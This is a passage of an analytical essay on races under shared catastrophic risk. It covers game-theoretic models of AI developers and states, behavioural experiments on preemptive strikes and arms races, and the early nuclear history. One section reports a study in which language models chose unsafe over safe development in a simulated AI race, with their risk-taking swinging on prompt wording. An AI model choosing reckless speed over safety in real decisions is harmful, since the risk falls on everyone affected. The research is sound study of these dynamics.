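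A race can persist at a higher hazard. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will go at full speed whatever happens. If the leader slowed to the pace of safety, it would give up (1 − *g*)*α*, or 5 per cent a year, in profit growth. The rival's progress would hurt the leader equally either way, so *β* does not affect its choice. The leader therefore gains by slowing only if the hazard is above 5 per cent.

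Below 2 per cent, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. Between 2 and 5 per cent, both are, and the firms face much the same problem as players in an assurance game. Above 5 per cent, only pacing is. These results are for strategies that depend only on current capabilities and safety, not on past behaviour. If *g* rises to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 1 and 2.5 per cent, so faster safety progress favours pacing. Greater patience either favours pacing too or makes no difference.

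None of these regions is a prisoner's dilemma, because the firms can see and respond to each other's moves, but this does not protect the rest of society. At a hazard of 1.9 per cent a year, both firms prefer to race, even though thirty years of racing would carry a 43 per cent chance of disaster. They consider only their own lost profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also considered the losses to society.

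Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. If the hazard above the safety level is a constant 3 per cent a year, two evenly matched firms already above that level will pause only if safety can catch up within about 6.4 years. If it would take longer, the lost growth and continuing danger make a pause worth less than racing on. A pause may therefore be in both firms' interests early in the race but not later.

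Firms that can base their behaviour on what happened earlier have more options, some of which are dangerous. With the same numbers, there is an equilibrium in which both firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than they would by pacing, so both are happy to continue.

### When firms can hide their progress

AI developers often have more capable systems in their laboratories than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, a capability brings profit and danger only when the firm deploys it, and the rival cannot see it until then. A firm that secretly speeds up can use the lag to build a lead that its rival will never make up, even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

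Even if both firms prefer pacing, they may then still race. With the numbers used above and a constant hazard of 2.1 per cent a year, joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than about 13 months. At 2.5 per cent the lag can be up to 5.6 years, and at 3 per cent almost 12 years. Below 2 per cent no lag is short enough, and above 5 per cent pacing can survive any lag. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when the firms only slightly prefer it to racing. Between 2 and 5 per cent, secrecy can bring back the prisoner's dilemma that visibility had removed.

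A firm may gain by giving up its secrecy, because this makes its restraint believable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators inside a company could report on its unreleased systems, and mentions METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information can make a race more dangerous, but this result depends on their assumption that teams choose once and cannot react. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can also respond to what it learns, and the prospect of that response can restrain its rival. Whether transparency helps therefore depends on whether rivals still have time to act on what they learn.

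### When a larger catastrophe does not deter

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's main models, greater danger favours restraint. David Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026). His paper is about two states racing to deploy AGI, but he thinks the argument applies to any race in which the winner takes most of the prize and everyone shares the risk.

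Suppose that deployment has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe. The side that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. If all goes well, there is a prize worth *V*, of which the other side, the follower, receives a share *S*. If there is a catastrophe, each side loses *D*. The expected payoffs are:

- leader: (1 − *S*)(1 − *q*)*V* − *qD* − *I*
- follower: *S*(1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*

The term *qD* appears in both, because the follower suffers the catastrophe as well. The difference between them is therefore

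(1 − 2*S*)(1 − *q*)*V* − *I*,

which does not contain *D*. If a state is choosing only between leading and following, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to its choice.

Let *q* be 20 per cent, *V* 100, *I* 10 and *D* 1,000, and let the winner take everything. The leader then expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each side prefers to lead by a margin of 70. Doubling *D* raises the expected losses to 330 and 400 but leaves the margin unchanged. With *D* at 1,000, a state will want to deploy before its rival if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. The range between these values is the "suicide region", and doubling *D* raises its upper limit to 512.5.

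The algebra is correct, but it leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. If that outcome is worth zero and *D* is 1,000, a state that is sure its rival will hold back does better by holding back too, since deploying would bring a loss of 130. If it thinks the rival will deploy with probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 200*p*, so it should deploy only if *p* is above 130/200, or 65 per cent. Ellsberg used the same ratio for a nuclear first strike.

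If *D* is 2,000, the threshold rises to 330/400, or about 83 per cent. A larger catastrophe widens the suicide region, as Tan says, but a state in that region also needs to be surer that its rival will deploy before it deploys itself. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold approaches 100 per cent as *D* grows. The cancellation is complete only when a state is certain that its rival will deploy if the state itself does not.

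Tan makes that assumption deliberately. He contrasts his work with the RAND model, in which mutual restraint is stable if the shared harm is great enough, and says his own applies once a race is under way and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. That may describe some races, but the dispute is over whether a state can still influence its rival, and Tan assumes it can't.

The argument also depends on the risk being the same whoever deploys. In Tan's model the chance of a safe outcome rises with the time spent on safety research, but he compares leading and following at the same moment. Suppose a state would give its rival time to cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent by standing aside. With *D* at 500, the state would still deploy, because it would expect to lose 30 by leading and 50 by following. With *D* at 1,000, it would expect to lose 130 by leading and 100 by following,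 so the larger catastrophe would deter it from deploying.

A difference in risk can also strengthen the incentive to race. If a state thinks that its own system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 25 per cent chance, the advantage of leading over following is 120 when *D* is 1,000 and 170 when *D* is 2,000. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". If each state believes that it is more careful than its rivals, the states most worried about catastrophe may race the hardest.

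For the same reason, he expects that a limited disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. But if each side still thinks the other might hold back, evidence of a larger *D* would raise the threshold for deploying, and a warning shot could slow the race by itself.

### Why the two accounts differ

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can end the danger by stopping, because the other firm notices and stops too. In Tan's model, a state can affect only who deploys. Deployment is irreversible and ends the race, leaving the follower no way to respond.

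Their models lead to the same conclusion when a firm cannot influence its rival. In the example with a constant 20 per cent hazard, a firm whose rival will never stop expects 4.8 years' profit if it races and 3.2 if it stops. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, racing is better against such a rival at every level of hazard, because the firm faces the danger either way. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether one side's restraint can change what the other does, and less about how either side values a catastrophe.

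A danger can also fail to deter firms if it persists after they have all stopped. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that remains dangerous once it exists, so stopping only keeps the hazard from rising further. A firm should stop when its proportional gain in profit falls to the yearly increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. If the gain is 6 per cent, the discount rate is 5 per cent, and the hazard is 8 per cent and rising by one percentage point a year, the ratio is 1/13, or 7.7 per cent, and the firm stops. If the hazard is 18 per cent and the other figures are unchanged, the ratio is 1/23, or 4.3 per cent, and the firm continues.

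A firm that already faces severe danger has less future profit to protect, so in this version, raising the hazard equally at every stage of development prolongs the race. This is close to Tan's result but has a different cause. The outcome depends on whether the main danger comes from taking a new step, such as testing a new weapon, or from possessing something that could fail at any time.

### Liability and a shared prize

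Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is a liability that falls only on the side that deploys, so it does not cancel out when the payoffs from leading and following are compared. In the example with *D* at 1,000, leading is better than following by 70. A liability of more than 350, payable if deployment goes wrong, would have an expected cost of more than 70 and would remove the incentive to lead.

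That amount is enough for a prize of 100. To make the leader as cautious as someone deciding for both sides, whatever the size of the prize, the liability has to be 2*D*, or 2,000, because each side would lose *D*. If the rest of the world would also suffer, the liability would have to be far higher.

A real catastrophe might leave no courts, no company and no one to receive the money, so Tan wants the developer to hand it over before deployment, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond, which pays out when a defined event occurs. The developer would lose the money for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Tan's formula, however, charges the developer only when deployment goes wrong. In the example, a deposit of just over 70 would be enough if the developer were certain to lose it.

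He concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still reduce the incentive to deploy, and he thinks liability would work best for serious disasters that most people survive. But a developer that expected complete dominance might be willing to pay the deposit, and nobody could require a great power to make one.

The second remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause like the one Bova and colleagues examined. In the example with *V* at 100, giving the loser 44 per cent would remove the incentive to lead. Under Tan's formula, the share needed to match the socially best threshold is about 49 per cent, and it approaches half as *D* increases. With an equal split, winning brings no advantage, so each side can decide whether deployment is worth its risks.

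Liability therefore makes reckless deployment more expensive, and sharing reduces the fear of losing. An equal split works for any *D*, so nobody has to value the catastrophe precisely. But sharing depends on the winner keeping its promise, which is the same commitment problem that can lead to preventive war.

Tan thinks inspections alone would not be enough. As long as they showed that a rival was years from success, the leader could take its time. But if they showed that one side was about to succeed, the other might deploy an unsafe system at once. He therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize, to make that rush less tempting.

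### How much of the haste comes from the contest

A developer may hurry because it wants to win, or because others will bear most of the danger it creates. Li Gan tries to separate these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. (The finding about dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms, mentioned earlier, is one that Gan reports from separate work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.)

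In Gan's model, three AI laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. That share stays fixed from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each laboratory devotes 5 per cent to safety, and safety knowledge builds up over time, so going slowly usually reduces the danger. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three, but surpassing the experts early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

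When the laboratories race, they spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06 per cent. The same progress would then take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 5.8 per cent, or to 4.1 per cent if the rule also raised the safety share to 25 per cent. Raising the safety share without limiting research would lower the risk only to 54 per cent, partly because the laboratories would respond by racing faster.

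These inputs are scenario assumptions, and Gan says they are not estimates of any company's capabilities or of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the 50 per cent research share, then sets how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the model produces that share. Because Gan chose the racing figures in advance, the model's contribution is to compare them with the outcome under a common rule.

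Under the common rule, another month's delay is justified if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 per cent, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory will delay only for a reduction of at least 8.3 per cent. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 per cent. Competition for the prize adds the other 7.5 percentage points.

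It might seem to follow that the contest explains nearly all of the extra danger, but the answer depends on which cause Gan removes first:

| | Chance of catastrophe | Contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the contest first | falls from 75 to 12 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Remove the risk externality first | falls from 75 to 33 per cent | 39 per cent |
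| Average of the two orders | | 65 per cent |

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including a better chance of the prize. Removing either cause therefore weakens the effect of the other. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's share is 69 per cent when Gan removes the contest first, 20 per cent when he removes it second, and 44 per cent on average. Even under the model's own assumptions, neither cause always matters more.

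Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If only one laboratory adopts the 0.06 per cent research share, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. Gan also finds that safety audits without a limit on speed, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, would not remove the incentive to race.

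Complete openness would have a much larger effect. If every laboratory immediately published all its findings on capability, none could get ahead, and each would face the full danger of its own research. They would then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan regards this as an ideal case because real laboratories publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

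In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to follow the common rule would fail because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. But the laboratories choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot respond when a rival breaks its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and the threat of a response lets them keep to a slower pace without an outside authority.

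## Experiments: what people do in these games

Game theorists have to assume how rivals think, but experimenters can put people in the same position and record what they choose. Most of these experiments use students or online volunteers who play for small sums, so the results are better for showing which features of a game change behaviour than for predicting how often a government would attack.

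### Attacking out of fear

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game in which nobody could profit by attacking. Two players each started with 1,500 yen and could press a button on a screen at any time within 60 seconds. If neither did, both kept all their money. The first to press paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and disabled that player's button.

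Greed could not explain an attack, because attacking always cost money. A player might attack out of fear, or out of spite, since a successful attack left the attacker with 1,400 yen and the victim with 500. To separate these motives, the researchers also ran a version in which only one player could attack. A follow-up, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017), reports that almost half of the players attacked when both could, but only one in 26 did when the other player could not.

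Striking first reduces a player's expected loss when the chance that the other player will attack is above *a*/(*a* + *b* − *c*). Here *a*, the loss from attacking a peaceful player, is 100 yen, and *b*, the loss from being attacked, is 1,000. If both players try to attack and each is equally likely to be faster, each expects to lose 550 yen, which is *c*. The threshold is therefore 100/550, or about 18 per cent. Simunovic's thesis on the same research, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes players as attacking with no reasonable expectation that the other side would want to. Nobody could gain by starting a fight, but with about half of the players attacking, fear of an attack was justified, because a player would lose 500 yen on average by waiting and 325 by attacking.

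Mifune and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 176 students at Hokkaido University and lower stakes. Each student started with 1,000 yen, then worth about 9 US dollars, and the victim of an attack lost 500. These changes raised the threshold to 33 per cent. Only 19 per cent of the students attacked, so waiting was the better choice. The theory predicts a fall, but the two experiments also used different players and time limits, so the stakes may not fully explain it. Thirty per cent of men attacked, compared with 5 per cent of women.

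Mifune and colleagues divided the students into two groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The students attacked members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other, so they did not need to see their opponents as enemies to attack them. But these groups had no history of conflict. *War or Peace?* reports a similar game between American, Chinese and Japanese participants that added a second, blue button as a defensive alternative. In each country, most of those who had chosen to attack switched to the blue button. Chinese and Japanese participants were more likely to stick with attacking when they faced each other than when they faced Americans. Even so, only 15 per cent of the Chinese participants stuck with attacking against Japanese opponents, and 24 per cent of the Japanese participants against Chinese ones.

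A replication in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* separated fear from other motives less cleanly. When both sides could attack, 57 per cent of participants did, compared with 32 per cent of those whose opponent was harmless. Fear still raised the attack rate, but some of those who attacked a harmless opponent may have acted from spite, and others may just have wanted to press a button. When the researchers added a blue button, 11 per cent of the participants who faced no threat pressed that too.

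The blue button had a large effect on frightened players. When both sides could attack, 46 per cent chose the defensive option and only 13 per cent attacked, no more than among players with a harmless opponent. This supports Schelling's argument for weapons and defences that protect their owner without threatening others. It also suggests that the original game overstates how aggressive people are, because attacking was the only way to feel safe in it.

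In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) studied a longer game in which two players earned money over many rounds. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earlier earnings and most future ones and could no longer strike back. The attacker gained no money, only safety from a later attack. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and they found that mutual trust could greatly reduce hostility.

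In their later work on arms races, Abbink and colleagues report that up to 80 per cent of the players struck. The rate may have been so high partly because a long game gives each player many chances to strike, which gives the other more to fear. The results show that fear can destroy cooperation in an assurance game. But in both this game and the button game, a successful attack never earned more than peace, so neither tested how people behave when it does.

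### Weapons, secrecy and trade

An attack always disarmed the victim in these games, but the arms-race experiment by Abbink and colleagues let players affect whether it would. The 228 participants, all Australian undergraduates, played in pairs for 13 rounds and earned an average of 31.50 Australian dollars. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player won between 1.70 and 3.40 dollars in a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. A player could also strike for another 1.50 dollars.

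A strike by the better-armed player wiped out all the victim's past earnings and 90 per cent of future ones. If the two had the same number of rockets, a strike by either ruined both. A weaker player who struck ruined only itself. Players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never have bought a rocket or struck. Many students did both:

| Version of the game | Pairs in which a player struck | Average spent on rockets by each player |
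|---|---|---|
| Equal start, arsenals visible | 13 of 29 (45%) | $7.22 |
| Equal start, arsenals hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | $7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, arsenals visible | 21 of 30 (70%) | $2.43 |
| The same half-rocket lead, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | $3.27 |

When the players started equal and could see each other's arsenals, 12 of the 29 pairs bought rockets in every round and never fought. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point, and in 13 of those the leader struck, usually at once. The certainty of retaliation kept the peace, as the theory of second-strike capability predicts, but it was expensive, because a player who bought a rocket every round spent 12 dollars on weapons that nobody used.

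Hiding the arsenals reduced strikes because players could not tell who was ahead. In 16 of the pairs with hidden arsenals, one side led at some point without knowing it, and none of these leads resulted in a strike. The three strikes that did occur all ruined both players, and one of the students later said that striking had been a mistake. The drop in strikes matches the theory that a surprise attack is less tempting when it is less reliable. But the players knew exactly what a rocket could do and that a rival could gain only one per round. Secrecy might have frightened them more if the other side could have been hiding a decisive new weapon.

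A small lead was more dangerous than a large one. In the version that gave one player a head start, 15 of the 21 strikes happened when the players were half a rocket apart. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A player who is half a rocket behind can take the lead with a single purchase, so the leader has reason to strike first. With a gap of one and a half, the leader has time to see the other player arming and respond. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, unequal strength can also keep the peace, and this experiment suggests that the inequality has to be large enough for the stronger side to feel secure.

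Trade brought the strike rate down from 70 to 27 per cent. In each round with trade, the two players could divide 7 dollars if they agreed on how to share it. Otherwise, each got only the smaller sum won in the lottery. After a strike, no more deals were possible. Pairs that stayed at peace agreed 224 times out of 228. Trade made attacking a peaceful partner more expensive, which raises the threshold for striking first. Reaching a fair deal every round may also have built trust, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects. Trade did not significantly change spending on rockets.

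*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports an experiment with a two-stage game. In each stage, a rising power made an offer, and a declining power either accepted it or went to war. The rising power's chance of winning increased between the stages. There were fewer wars when this increase was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself, and both results fit the theory.

Communication and repeated interaction also reduced the number of wars. Repeated interaction gives a rising power a reputation to protect. The effect of communication is more surprising, because talk should not reassure a declining power that fears what its rival will do once it is strong. People may dislike breaking their word even when nothing forces them to keep it, and may expect others to feel the same. But a government may not feel bound by a promise its predecessor made.

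### Sharing the risk of a catastrophe

Other experiments test what people will pay to avoid a loss that would hit their whole group. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into thirty groups of six and gave each student 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a student could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. If the group collected 120 euros, everyone kept the money they had left. If it collected less, all six faced the same risk of losing that money.

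When that risk was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent, one of another ten did, and at 10 per cent, none of the remaining groups did.

Some of these failures made financial sense. If every student paid an equal share of the target, each was sure to keep 20 euros. If nobody paid anything, each could expect to keep 36 euros at the lowest risk, 20 at the middle risk and 4 at the highest. Groups at the lowest risk therefore did better by gambling, but half of the groups at the highest risk failed even though they had a great deal to gain by paying. The students could not talk to each other or punish anyone who paid too little, so the result shows how hard it is to cooperate without the tools that governments usually have.

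Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested his prediction that a known threshold for catastrophe makes cooperation much easier. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), players in groups of ten could make proposals and non-binding pledges before deciding how much to contribute. In one version, they knew that catastrophe would strike unless the group contributed at least 150 units. In another, they knew only that the required amount was between 100 and 200.

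Groups usually avoided the catastrophe when they knew the threshold. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know it, even though the average threshold was the same and players could still make pledges. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. All three results match the theory.

A follow-up by the same two economists, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), varied the width of the range. Groups often stayed out of danger when the range was narrower than a certain width, but almost never when it was wider. A modest improvement in knowledge may therefore achieve nothing unless it brings the range below that width. The players knew the true range and the odds within it. Governments that face a new technology may disagree about both, and these experiments do not test the effect of such disagreement.

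The danger in these games is that players do too little. In *Solar Geoengineering May Lead to Excessive Cooling and High Strategic Uncertainty* (2020), Anna Lou Abatayo and colleagues studied the opposite problem, Weitzman's "free driver", in which players do too much. Players represented countries that wanted different amounts of cooling, and the total affected all of them. As Weitzman predicted, the players who wanted the most cooling pushed the total beyond what was best for the group.

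Abatayo and colleagues also let players counteract each other's cooling, a possible check on a free driver. Players spent money working against each other, which led to heavy losses and large inequalities. This suggests that the ability to retaliate in kind is a poor substitute for an agreement. However, the players had no alliances, sanctions or armed forces with which to restrain anyone, so the experiment cannot show whether a real free driver would get its way.

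### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han let players choose between safety and speed over a series of rounds, which most experiments on contests do not do. They recruited participants online and paired them as companies racing for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 people. Each received 2 pounds for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to 5 pounds.

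In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid slightly more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth 2 pounds, and tied players split it.

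Players who chose unsafe development risked a setback if they won the race, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, the more likely a setback became, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent for a winner who had never chosen safe development. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time in both cases. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to predict behaviour in the race, but it did not.

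The researchers added the 10 per cent version later, after seeing these results. Players in that group chose unsafe development more often, 64 per cent of the time. But 69 per cent of them were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of players in the 60 per cent version. The difference in unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

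The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. In a race of average length, which is nine rounds, that one round creates a 7 per cent chance of a setback if the maximum risk is 60 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance if it is 90 per cent. A player who wanted only a narrow lead therefore had little reason to play the two versions differently.

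The researchers found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence that falling behind leads to risk-taking is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just been safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A simpler version, which assumed that a lead has the same effect whatever the players have just done, gave a small, non-significant result in the opposite direction. When the analysis allowed for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others, the effects of the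 rival's last move and of race position both fell just short of significance.

Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations found after the fact, and that each choice depends on the whole history of the race. A new experiment could settle whether the associations are causal by randomly assigning some players a lead, or by having a computer play the rival's moves.

A more basic limit is that only the winner could suffer a setback, as in Han's earlier model, where an accident ruins only the careless developer. The experiment shows that people will take large risks with their own earnings to avoid losing a race, but not whether they would take the same risks with everyone's. If a setback hurt every player, they might be more reckless, because others would bear part of the loss, or more careful, because they would not want to hurt anyone. Cautious players would also lose an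 advantage they had in this experiment, where anyone who lost the race was completely safe.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had large language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The human players chose it 56 per cent of the time.

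Although the averages were similar, human players varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of strategies. Claude Opus 5, for instance, made the unsafe choice in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent, but people did not switch in this way. Telling a model to play as someone with a high tolerance for risk, instead of a low one, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, but human players' measured risk tolerance had almost no relation to how they played.

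The models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. The other models might have scored differently. The researchers describe all their findings as exploratory.

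They also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. Neither model became steadily more or less reckless as the number of players grew. The payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players, so these races don't test the theoretical claim that more competitors usually mean more danger. For now, the study is more useful for learning how to test language models than for predicting how companies or governments would race. It would matter more directly if an organisation let such a model make decisions of this kind, since a sentence in its instructions could largely determine how much risk it took.

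### Strategy games with teams

The role-playing game "Intelligence Rising" is closer to real politics but much less controlled. Teams act as governments and technology companies while AI becomes more powerful, and they can negotiate, compete and make agreements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years.

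The game's organisers report that races tended to make the situation unstable, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Teams often reached agreements but had trouble making them robust. These observations fit the theory of commitment problems and come from a setting where players could talk at length. But they are the organisers' impressions, and the game had no control groups or money at stake. Its designers also decided how fast AI would advance and how dangerous it would be, so the outcomes partly reflect their assumptions.

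### From the laboratory to governments and boards

The theory did best at predicting how a change in the rules would affect behaviour. Behaviour shifted in the expected direction when experimenters took away the other side's weapon, guaranteed retaliation, made an attack forfeit future trade or revealed the threshold for a catastrophe. The main exception is the race experiment, where raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent had no clear effect. According to Pham and colleagues, a standard evolutionary model of that game predicts that players will choose unsafe development 99 per cent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle level and 2 per cent at the highest. People chose it between 56 and 64 per cent of the time at all three levels.

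The theory was also poor at predicting how often people would attack. Standard analysis of the arms-race game predicts no strikes, yet a player struck in 45 per cent of pairs in the basic version. Models that assume everyone is rational, and that everyone knows it, leave out the doubt that made these players attack. Models such as Schelling's or Baliga and Sjöström's, which allow for some chance of a dangerous opponent, explain the results better. The experiments did not measure those doubts precisely enough to tell which model is right.

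The small stakes in these experiments matter less than they may seem to, because the threshold for striking first depends on the ratio between losses. Multiplying every loss by a million would not change it for someone who simply compares expected losses. But the ratios in the laboratory are very different from those between nuclear powers. In the first button game, attacking a peaceful opponent led to a tenth of the loss from being attacked. For a state facing an opponent with secure retaliation, the two losses could be nearly equal. A leader may also be more reluctant to kill millions of people than a student is to cost a stranger 1,000 yen. An attack rate of almost half in the laboratory is therefore no guide to how often states would strike.

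Governments also usually have more time to decide than players did in the original button game, where almost everyone who attacked did so within the first second. Advisers can use that time to question a decision, although a missile warning may leave leaders only minutes. Governments can build trust over decades, which the experiments suggest would help, but they also inherit old grievances.

Groups do not necessarily decide more calmly than individuals. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, compared individuals with groups of three in a version of the button game. Attacks were most common when a group faced a single person. The researchers had expected the most attacks against groups, because earlier research had found that people fear groups more than individuals. Three students differ greatly from a cabinet or a company board, whose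 members answer to voters or shareholders and may lose their positions if a rival gets ahead.

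## The nuclear record: what was built, what was used and what was not

Nuclear weapons have provided the longest real-world test of these theories. Since 1945 governments have had to decide whether to build them, test them, use them in war, or try to destroy a rival with them, and the record differs sharply across these decisions. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and governments have exploded more than 2,000 in tests. One state has used them in war, twice, in August 1945, and none has attempted an all-out nuclear attack.

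### Building the bomb

*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon, describes the Manhattan Project as a preemptive race against Nazi Germany. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable because Germany had led the world in nuclear physics, but the Germans never came close to building one. The study weighs several explanations for this. Nazi persecution had driven out many of the best physicists, and those who stayed may have been reluctant to arm Hitler. Germany may also have lacked the close cooperation between universities, industry and government that a project of that size needed. Under any of these explanations, American leaders overestimated their rival, though even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly could have justified a large effort.

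Fear of Germany better explains why the Manhattan Project began than why it continued. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the first bomb in July. By then the government had spent about 2 billion dollars and wanted to end the war with Japan. Some officials, including General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, also feared that another country, perhaps the Soviet Union, might get the bomb first.

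In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists chaired by James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan that August, killing an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year. This remains the only use of nuclear weapons in war, and it was against a country that could not retaliate in kind.

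In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States offered to give up its bombs and place all nuclear industry under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *Historical Trends on Preemption* notes that Stalin was determined to have a bomb and may have feared foreign inspectors, but also that sceptics fairly objected that the United States would probably win a new race if the agreement broke down. Only American scientists had built a bomb before, and the United States would have kept that advantage even after destroying its weapons.

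### Who decided about the atmosphere

The calculation behind "Castle Bravissimo" began in 1942, when Edward Teller suggested to physicists at Berkeley that a nuclear explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Robert Oppenheimer took the danger seriously enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the physics. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think the reaction could not sustain itself.

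Compton wrote in a 1956 memoir that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him, reported in 1959 that he had set the limit at about three chances in a million. Bostrom's imaginary leaders accept a risk over 3,000 times larger. If the story is true, at least one of the people in charge would rather have lost the race than exceed that limit. But Compton told it long after the test had succeeded, and Bethe denied that anyone had worked out such odds, because he thought ignition was impossible.

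Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the physics in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first explosion. They found that the heated air would always lose energy faster than it gained it. The margin fell to a factor of about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, but reaching those would have required much larger bombs than anyone was then considering. They recommended further work. They were right that the atmosphere was safe, but a few physicists and officials had decided in secret to go ahead with the first test, and nobody else exposed to the risk had a say. The mistake about lithium at Castle Bravo in 1954 shows that weapons scientists could get an important calculation wrong.

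### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Bostrom notes that spies in the Manhattan Project had helped, but the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without them. American officials then had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, whose power had no obvious upper limit.

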